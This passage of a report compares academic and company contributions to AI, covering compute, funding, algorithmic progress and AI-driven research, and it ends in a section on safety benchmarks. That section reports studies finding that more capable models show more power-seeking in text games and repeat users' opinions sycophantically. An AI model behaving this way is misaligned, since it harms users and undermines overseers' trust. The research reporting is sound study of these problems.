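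But two groups can move towards the same topic because it is promising. Google researchers developed the transformer, for example, and university researchers had good scientific reasons to study it. Close contact also makes it easier to exchange ideas. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that similar knowledge speeds up cooperation, as well as research suggesting that too much similarity can trap a field in one approach.

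Supporters of company involvement argue that it gives universities real problems and resources they would otherwise lack. A professor can learn from a company how a model fails when millions of people use it, which may raise a scientific question that small experiments would not reveal. Earlier research cited by Yamauchi and Katsurai found that joint AI papers were more likely than others to contain new and important knowledge. However, companies may choose to work with the most capable professors, who would have written better papers anyway.

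Yamauchi and Katsurai also trained a language model to tell joint papers from papers without company authors, using only their abstracts. On equal numbers of each, the model was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. This suggests that a company partner does not greatly change what a university group studies. It does not rule out that companies have changed the priorities of the whole field, because papers without company authors would then have changed too.

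A better test would follow professors before and after they received company money and compare them with similar professors who narrowly missed out. The results might differ between the two countries. Chinese companies could influence research directly through their contracts. US companies fund a much smaller share of university research, so they probably influence it more through the jobs, data and compute they can offer.

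## How much computing power universities have, and what they can build with it

Universities rarely build the largest AI models any more. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, companies made 87, universities and companies together made five, and universities alone made one. Other organisations made the remaining two. Most university groups can use only a few chips at a time, so they study and adapt models that companies have trained.

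### How large models moved to companies

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. The training took less than a week on two graphics chips designed for video games. Universities released most of the important models until 2014, according to the 2023 AI Index. In 2022, companies released 32 and universities released three.

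Universities have fallen behind companies mainly because the compute used to train the largest models has grown so much. AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of companies' leading AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. At those rates, the gap widens about eightfold in six years.

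Stanford HAI attributed 50 of the 2025 models to the United States and 30 to China, using Epoch's list as of 12 February 2026. The index's higher figures of 59 and 35 probably come from a later version of the list, since Epoch keeps adding models. A model counts for every country where any of its authors works, so some models count twice.

### What the list of notable models leaves out

Epoch's staff search papers, news and company announcements for models, then decide which are notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria, which Epoch AI sets out in its documentation:

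- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- it cost more than $1 million to train, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it was the best model of its time at a task of real interest;
- it is historically important, or Epoch's staff judge it equally notable for another reason.

The criteria for cost and users favour companies. Citations take years to build up, so a university model from 2025 could still be added later. The list also covers trained models rather than ideas. Epoch gives the example of a paper that used small models playing board games to study how performance grows with compute, which is not on the list because it had too few citations and did not aim for record results. The Michigan student's memory-saving method would probably be left out too, even if every frontier developer adopted it.

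The rule for classifying developers also obscures some university work. A model counts as a joint project only if at least 30% of its authors come from universities and at least 30% from companies, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*. A model with a fifth of its authors from universities and the rest from a company should therefore count as a company model.

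Our World in Data warns that the 2026 figures for notable models are incomplete. Epoch had tracked more than 3,700 models of all kinds by late November, up from 3,545 in June.

### How many chips academics can use

In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024. A typical researcher could use four chips for days at a time. Only 10% could use Nvidia's H100, then its newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no money to rent chips from cloud companies. Some waited two or three days for a turn on their university's machines. The sample was small and recruited through social media and academic message groups, so it may not represent academics in general.

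A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined almost 5,900 conference papers from 2022–2024 about general-purpose models and found a similar figure, a median of four chips. Papers tend to understate the total. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46% of these authors had used more chips than the paper stated, often for experiments left out of the paper.

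*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent figures, which also allow a comparison between China and the United States. It uses the types and numbers of chips reported in papers at three leading language-processing conferences. The median paper's hardware could perform 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure equals four of Nvidia's A100 chips, which came out in 2020.

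About 30% of the papers involving China ranked in the top fifth of their year for computing power, the highest share of any country. The United States also had more than its proportional share. But these figures include company papers, which tend to use more powerful hardware, so they don't show that Chinese universities have more chips than American ones. Fewer than 40% of the papers gave both the type and number of chips.

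Averages also hide large differences between universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) compared 146 leading US research universities. In states that have historically won little federal research money, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal year 2024, while the median elsewhere was $14.9 million.

More computing power does not guarantee more influence. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020–2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power had at least 84% of the total each year but no more than 32% of the citations.

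### Training Kimi K2 on a university cluster

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

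The training time follows from a simple formula:

Time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% is a good result for a large run.

Suppose a university uses all 100 A100 chips in its cluster for this model. Each chip can perform up to 310 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the cluster performs 1.24 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The run would take 240 million seconds, or 7.6 years.

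| Hardware | Time to train Kimi K2 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 4 A100 chips, a typical researcher's share | 190 years |
| 100 A100 chips, the whole cluster in the example | 7.6 years |
| 1,000 H100 chips, each about three times as fast | 87 days |

The first row is theoretical, because Kimi K2 would not fit in the memory of four A100s. The second row may be optimistic, because Khandelwal and colleagues found that smaller models took on average six times as long to train with default settings as they would at full utilisation. At that rate, the cluster would need 18 years.

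Renting 1,000 H100s for 87 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $4.2 million, seven times the Michigan grant. This estimate excludes staff, failed runs and the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant.

Universities can still train much smaller models. The same cluster could train a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in about a month. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short test runs that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days with careful settings or 41 days with default ones. Models of this size are enough to compare two training methods fairly on a small scale, but not to find out whether the better one still works in a frontier model.

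### Public computing, vouchers and donations

The main US scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on machines that government agencies and companies provide. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

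In September 2026, NSF started to make NAIRR permanent by funding an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run it. The operations centre will coordinate the providers, train users and run the website where researchers apply. Even if all the money were spent on H100s at $30,000 each, it would buy fewer than 1,200.

NSF is also planning regional hubs, described in *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). Universities form a group with partners such as companies, charities and state governments. NSF pays for technical staff and training, but the group must find the money for computing, including chips. The first proposals were due in November 2026. This could attract a lot of outside money, but it favours states that already have rich universities or willing donors.

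China relies more on local governments. Many cities have built public computing centres and rent time on them to companies and universities. The Wuhan centre opened in 2021 with Huawei's Ascend chips and about as much computing power as 320 A100s. Some cities also issue compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting chips. In early 2025, Chinese news outlets reported that much of the country's new computing capacity was idle, so building more centres may help universities less than making the existing ones cheaper and easier to use.

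| Scheme | Size | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | About 900 teams and educators by mid-2026 | US researchers and educators whose applications succeed | Time on public and company machines |
| NSF's regional hubs | About $100 million for some ten hubs | Universities and colleges in the hub's region | Staff and training, with chips paid for by the hub's members |
| Shenzhen's vouchers | Up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year | Companies, universities and institutes training large models | Usually up to half of the rental bill, with a limit of 10 million yuan |
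| Nvidia's gift to the University of Florida (2020) | $50 million, half of it from one of Nvidia's founders | Mainly the university's own researchers | A supercomputer with 1,120 A100s |

None of these schemes would easily give one university group enough computing power to train a model like Kimi K2. If the training run cost 30 million yuan in Shenzhen, the voucher would cover only a third of it. The Florida machine could finish the run in about eight months, but nobody else could use it during that time.

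The schemes are more useful for medium-sized projects that need, say, 50 chips for a week. Even then, well-equipped universities tend to benefit most. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up 71% of the users of NSF's national computing systems and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. These universities have more staff to help with applications and more researchers who already know how to use large machines.

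Donations can arrive faster than public money, but the company chooses who gets them and which products they include. A laboratory that writes its software for donated Nvidia chips may find it expensive to switch to another maker's chips later.

### US export controls and Chinese universities

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold versions of the A100 and H100 in China with slower connections between chips, until the government restricted those too in 2023. The government has changed the rules several times since then. Institutions on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, face tighter limits. They include Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and, since March 2025, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

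Chinese universities can use chips they bought earlier, rent time from Chinese cloud companies or switch to Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Switching takes work because most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips. A student who switches may have to rewrite and retest code that an American student can run as downloaded.

The controls probably affect large projects more than ordinary university research. Four older chips are enough for many papers, but a university that wants to link a thousand new chips has fewer alternatives. Chinese papers ranked high for computing power in Chen and colleagues' data even after the controls began, though published papers don't show which projects researchers gave up for lack of chips.

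### What open-weight models make possible

Researchers who download an open-weight model avoid most of the cost of training. Within the terms of the licence, they can examine the model's internal calculations, test its safeguards or train it further for a new task without asking the developer's permission. In Hao and colleagues' papers from 2022–2024, researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. Chinese companies have since released many strong alternatives, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Kimi.

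In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other US institutions improved the reasoning of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on just 1,000 worked examples. The resulting model, s1, beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, whereas training Kimi K2 from scratch would take about two million. The researchers needed so little computing power only because Alibaba had already done the original training.

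Downloading a model does not reveal how its developer trained it. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open source for only four, according to Stanford HAI. They often keep the training data secret too. Without the code and data, researchers can't repeat the training with one change to find out what caused a particular ability, or check whether the training data included the questions in a test.

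Researchers who test a new training method on only one model can easily credit the method with gains that come from abilities the model already had. In 2025, a group led by the University of Washington used reinforcement learning to improve a Qwen model's mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29 percentage points, but rewarding answers at random raised it by 21. Random rewards did not bring similar gains in Llama or OLMo models. The group concluded that the training had mostly brought out Qwen's existing abilities.

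OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is one of the few model families released with its training code and data. According to Stanford HAI, a version with 32 billion parameters matches Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, on several tests. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million to work with several universities on open models for scientists. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does may find such a model more useful than a stronger one whose training is secret.

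## Whether academic research measurably improves frontier models

University researchers invented several of the methods behind today's frontier models, and some of those methods brought large gains in tests. Nobody has measured how much weaker the models would be without university research as a whole. Tracing a method from a university to a model can prove that academics contributed, but not how much. Estimates of algorithmic progress measure the total gain from better methods, whoever invented them, while citations show which published work other researchers use. Sudden changes in public funding give the best evidence of what would happen without the research, but economists have mostly studied them outside AI.

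### Methods that began in universities

Until 2014, translation networks usually compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, so they lost much of the information in long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal let the network use every word of the original and give more weight to the relevant ones. This mechanism, called attention, later became the core of the transformer.

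Reinforcement learning took much longer to reach language models. Around 1980, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton at the University of Massachusetts Amherst began developing programs that learn by trial and error. One part of such a program chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow, so the program can detect when an action went better than expected. Sutton published one of the central methods in 1988 while at a laboratory of the telephone company GTE, so even this work was partly industrial.

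FlashAttention speeds up attention. Moving numbers between a chip's small, fast memory and its larger, slower one used to take much of the time. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford split the calculation into blocks that fit in the fast memory. FlashAttention performs the same calculation in a different order, so it loses no accuracy, unlike the Michigan student's invented method.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), also from Stanford, simplifies training on human judgements. The usual approach trains a second network to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model produce them. DPO skips the second network and adjusts the model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.

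PagedAttention, from the University of California, Berkeley, makes finished models cheaper to run. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or generated. Older software reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer and left most of it empty. PagedAttention allocates memory in small pages as the answer grows. This does not make a model more capable, but it helps developers who use reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate huge numbers of practice answers.

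Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) came from a company, DeepSeek, although its main authors included interns from Tsinghua and Peking University. It removes the critic from reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of the group:

Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

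If two of four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The correct answers then get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training therefore makes the correct answers more likely. Removing the critic saves a lot of memory because it is often as large as the model.

| Method | Gain in the original work | Who paid | Later users |
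|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014) | English–French translation score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 out of 100 | Mainly Canadian public funders | Nearly all developers of language models |
| Reinforcement learning (from about 1980) | No single figure | US Air Force, later also NSF | Most frontier developers |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Trained the GPT-2 model up to three times as fast as common software | NSF, other US agencies and companies | Users of PyTorch, a standard AI programming library |
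| DPO (2023) | Beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual method | Stanford and the US Navy, among others | Meta and Alibaba |
| PagedAttention (2023) | Served two to four times as many requests on the same chips | Mainly gifts from companies | Companies that run open-weight models |
| GRPO (2024) | Score on competition mathematics rose from 46.8% to 51.7% | Probably DeepSeek | DeepSeek and Nvidia |

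The gains in the table cannot be added up or ranked, because they measure different things on models that are now old and small. They show that publicly funded university work reached leading companies in both countries. They also show that the funder's nationality does little to restrict who uses a method, since Alibaba used DPO from Stanford and Nvidia used GRPO from China.

### What companies invented

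Companies produced several of the most important advances themselves. In 2017, Google researchers built the transformer by keeping attention and removing the part of the network that processed words one at a time. A transformer can process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 described how a model's mistakes fall predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. Developers could then estimate the results of a large training run before paying for it. In 2022, Google's subsidiary DeepMind found that OpenAI's formula had led developers to build models that were too large and train them on too little data.

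Reasoning training came to public attention in 2024 with o1, a model that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, reasoning training improves a model about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

The contributions of universities and companies are hard to separate. Jared Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University when he led the work on scaling laws at OpenAI. The transformer depends on attention, a technique from the University of Montreal, and training models to reason depends on ideas that Barto and Sutton began to develop about 40 years earlier.

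Like NSF's success stories, a list of famous methods leaves out the failures and doesn't show what would have happened without each method. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, and frontier developers surely ignored the great majority of them. In October 2014, a month after the Montreal group released its paper on attention, Facebook researchers published a related idea called memory networks, so a company might have developed attention on its own fairly soon.

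### How much better algorithms contribute

Analysts can estimate how much progress comes from better methods without knowing who invented them. They combine methods and computing power into effective compute, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines as the product of the two:

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, it doubles algorithmic efficiency. A developer who adopts it on the same chips has twice as much effective compute.

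Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. They combined results from many tests to place models on a single scale of ability, including models that had never taken the same test. This let them estimate how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older one.

Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Together, the two would multiply effective compute by 6 × 4 = 24 each year. Because they multiply, analysts divide the credit using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

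Algorithms' share = ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 4) = 1.79 ÷ 3.18 = 56%

The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and others (2024) found that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a 2.5-fold gain each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for only a 3,360-fold gain over the same period.

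| Estimate | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 56% |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2.5-fold | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 35% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2025 figure reflects performance on many tests, while the other two cover only pre-training.

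### A few large changes and many small ones

To find out which methods had produced the gains, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. Some methods evidently solve the same problem, so a developer who already uses one gains less from another.

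They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. The gains from the small improvements stayed about the same, but the advantage of transformers over long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading earlier design, grew steadily from about 8 times in small tests to 77 times at 2017 compute budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets, the switch from LSTMs to transformers would account for 72% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. DeepMind's correction to the balance between model size and data would account for another 16%, and the other improvements counted in the study would account for the remaining 12%.

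These percentages are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. To reach 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to project their results to runs with roughly a million times as much compute. A small error in the measured trend for LSTMs would change the percentages a lot. The finding that progress came mostly from a few changes is more believable than the exact shares, since the two largest changes still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions.

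The results also support Davidson's point that small tests can hide a method's value, which puts universities at a disadvantage. An academic can still have the original idea, as the Montreal group did, but is less likely to find out how important it is.

### Progress after pre-training

According to Anthropic, recent gains depend even more on methods than these estimates suggest. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities over the past few years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

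If training runs stopped growing, algorithms would account for all of the growth in effective compute. But compute would still matter, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data. The formula counts only the compute used in the training run, so everything companies learn from experiments is included in the algorithms' share. Part of that share is therefore a return on the companies' spending on chips.

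Anthropic's data also show why pre-training efficiency is an incomplete measure. Developers judge pre-training by its loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 predicted text better. Large-scale reinforcement learning explains much of the difference.

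Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning at the leading companies. The pre-training study by Gundlach and colleagues stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover this change. It also leaves out FlashAttention, which reduces the time a calculation takes but not the number of operations, which is what the study measures.

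### Why the algorithms' share is not academia's share

"Algorithms" in these estimates means everything except the amount of training compute, including work by company engineers, better training data and methods that companies never publish. The estimates don't divide the gains by inventor, and any attempt to do so raises the problem of how to share credit.

Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounted for 72% of the explained progress. If Google gets all the credit for the transformer, Google and DeepMind together produced 88% of the explained progress, and universities at most 12%. If Montreal gets half of that credit for attention, the academic share rises to at least 36%. Neither division is more correct than the other, because the transformer needed both contributions.

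The study gives universities no credit for methods that existed before 2012, including its baseline, the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed at the Technical University of Munich in the 1990s. Some of the later small improvements also came from universities. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh developed a now-standard way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, though the usual way to encode word order comes from Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen.

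A hypothetical example shows how much the answer could matter. Suppose universities supply a tenth of the sixfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured in logarithms. Without them, efficiency would grow fivefold a year. After five years, developers would have about 2.4 times less effective compute, and would reach any given level about three and a half months late. If universities supplied half instead, the delay would be almost two years. Both results assume companies would not have found the missing methods themselves, so the true delays would be shorter.

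Companies could narrow this range by recording where each method in a new model came from, such as a university paper, a colleague, another company or an AI system, and how much compute it saved in the final tests. Publishing even the totals, without technical details, would give outsiders better evidence than they have now.

### What the most-cited papers show

According to Stanford HAI, companies working alone wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Universities produced the most every year. Over the same period, China's count rose from 33 to 41 and the US count fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

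A drop in publishing by companies probably explains why universities seem to have become more important to AI just as companies have taken over building notable models. The list always has 100 places, so whenever a company keeps a major result secret, another paper takes its place. If companies had withheld 11 papers that would otherwise have made the 2024 list, their count would have fallen from 17 to six without any change in the quality of anyone's research.

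Some of China's rise relative to the United States could also reflect a difference in openness between their companies. The leading US companies disclose little about their training methods, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published detailed technical reports. But openness is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because universities write most of the highly cited papers and China's share of AI researchers has also grown.

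Citations are a weak measure of a paper's effect on frontier models. Academics cite each other, but engineers who adopt a method inside a company usually cite nobody. A review article can collect thousands of citations without adding a new method. Stanford HAI also warns that the list can change as papers gather more citations.

A better use of citations would be to trace the methods cited in the technical reports of open-weight models. This would still miss the most secretive companies, but it would measure what the developers of strong models say they used.

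### What happens when public funding changes

To find out whether public research causes private innovation, economists look for changes in funding that are unrelated to how promising the research is. Otherwise, the two could rise together only because governments fund fields in which companies were about to succeed anyway.

The rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) create such changes. Panels of scientists rank proposals within a scientific field, but separate institutes pay for research on different diseases, each from its own budget. Of two equally good proposals, one may therefore be funded and the other rejected because one institute has more money. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to between two and three more patents by private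 companies.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Tania Babina and colleagues, studied university researchers whose narrow fields suddenly lost federal money. These researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies, but they patented more. Private funding seems to have replaced some of the lost money, and private funders often owned the resulting patents. If the same happened in AI after NSF's cuts, companies might get as many inventions as before while fewer methods became public.

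Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas studied the economy-wide effects of large changes in the research budgets of five US agencies, including NSF, since the Second World War. They found that non-defence research raised productivity, although the full effect took many years. They estimate that government R&D accounted for a fifth to a quarter of business productivity growth over the period.

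These studies make it likely that public funding also helps AI companies, but they can't be used to estimate how much. A drug company usually needs a patent, which leaves a public record, while an AI company can use a published method without disclosing it. AI methods also spread within days, while many medical discoveries take years.

There seems to be no comparable study of frontier AI. The closest work is Gofman and Jin's research on the departures of AI professors, described earlier, which measured students' start-ups, not the quality of models. The fall in NSF grants in 2025 and 2026 may make a better test possible. Economists could compare AI topics that lost a lot of funding with similar ones that lost little, and check which methods later appeared in open-weight models. They would have to wait several years and separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of having fewer foreign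 students.

### Does the country that pays get the advantage?

A method published in one country can improve models in both, as in the Michigan example. But studies of other fields suggest that much of the benefit stays in the country where the research was done. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan examined US Department of Energy grants to small companies in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022). For every patent the grant winners produced, other organisations that learned from the work produced three more. About 60% of these additional patents were American. The United States has a much smaller share of the world's inventors, so distance and borders slowed the spread of knowledge. Published AI research with free code probably spreads further than the work of small energy companies.

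Canada's experience shows that early research does not necessarily produce leading companies. Canada spent public money on neural network research for decades, including work on attention and AlexNet. Google bought the start-up behind AlexNet in 2013, and Stanford HAI attributes only one notable model of 2025 to Canada. The country gained expertise, students and company laboratories in Toronto and Montreal, but other countries had larger technology companies and more money for chips.

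Work by Gundlach and colleagues gives another reason the benefits can go elsewhere. A method such as the transformer brings a larger gain to a developer with more compute, so when a university publishes one, the country with the largest training runs benefits most, whoever paid for the research. US models have generally used more compute than Chinese ones, so free publication may have favoured the United States even when the ideas came from abroad. This advantage would shrink if frontier developers stopped increasing the size of their training runs.

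National research strengths also persist for a long time despite open publication. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990–2021 into 150 topics and treated two topics as related if the same people tended to write about both. Countries were more likely to become strong in a new topic if they were already strong in related ones. China was especially strong in computer vision and classical statistical methods, while the United States specialised in a wider range of topics, including language and robotics.

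Papers on topics close to a country's existing strengths were also more likely to become highly cited. This fits the idea that people who already know a field get more out of new publications. Zhou and colleagues did not study changes in funding, though, and companies or universities may have built up several related topics at once for other reasons. Their data end before ChatGPT's release, when China's position in language models was much weaker than it is now.

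A government that wants an advantage over a rival probably gains less from funding published methods than from training researchers and keeping them in the country. The two are hard to separate because doctoral students usually learn to do research by producing publishable results. Classifying the results might keep some methods at home, but the government would lose the help of foreign researchers who find mistakes and improve on the work.

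### When AI systems do the research

Companies may need fewer ideas from universities if their own AI systems can produce them. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 is some of the strongest evidence that this is happening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that capabilities at the company were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

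Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. With sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency and fourfold growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast.

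Discovering better algorithms also takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the compute does not speed up. The speed of discovery then rises with the square root of the work, so discovering algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Because each new idea is harder to find than the last, Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12.

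If this is right, a published academic idea saves a company much less work than it used to. An AI system can propose a small change to a network, write the code and test it, which is the kind of work many university papers on AI methods report. Companies are then limited by compute for experiments, and universities have little of that to offer.

Readers have good reason to doubt the exact figures. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, because Anthropic removed them from the published text. Staff estimates are also unreliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

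Code output does not settle the matter either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what this implies for research, though some colleagues disagree with the assumptions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of other work that AI cannot speed up, they could finish at most twice as many projects, even if coding took no time.

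OpenAI's results are also mixed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimated that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022–2025, but measures of capability had not accelerated nearly as much. Researchers disagree about why. If better pre-training now improves capabilities less than it used to, a rapid series of small improvements may be worth less than it appears.

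Automating research work could even make some academic ideas more valuable. Companies have never had enough engineers to try every promising paper. A company whose AI systems can implement the ideas in new papers overnight could test many more of them, including ones that look unimpressive when tested on a university's few chips. This would favour unusual ideas over small improvements that an AI system could find by trial and error. The company's rivals would also benefit, because they could test the same papers.

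Automation could affect universities' other contribution, trained people, more than it affects their research. DeepSeek built a strong research team largely from recent graduates, and companies have long hired students to do the routine coding and testing that AI systems can now do. If companies mainly need people who can choose research questions and judge the results, they may hire fewer new PhD graduates and compete harder for experienced researchers. Universities would then find it harder to show students that five or six years of research training will lead to a job in AI.

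## Whether academic research measurably advances AI safety

Academic research has made AI models measurably safer in a few specific ways, but nobody has measured its effect on safety as a whole. Papers are easy to count, but there is no record of the accidents they may have prevented. Tests of a model's behaviour are more direct evidence, but scores on many safety tests rise whenever models become more capable, even without any work on safety.

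### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chatbots to find out which safety tests have this problem. They combined each chatbot's results on 12 ability tests, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, into one capability score. They weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the chatbots differ most. That combination captured 71% of the variation between the chatbots.

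They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 89% |
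| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

Ordinary ability tests correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first four tests in the table are hard to tell apart from ability tests. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models were better at recognising moral rules in ETHICS but broke them more often in the MACHIAVELLI games, which suggests that a model can get better at recognising what is right without behaving better.

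A property can be worth improving even if its correlation is high. People are better off with a chatbot that avoids medical myths, whatever the reason for the improvement. But if a larger model would have brought the same benefit anyway, the improvement is weak evidence that safety research helped. A test with a low correlation can still be a bad test, because random scores would also have a correlation close to zero. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be different for current ones.

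### Measures that allow for capability

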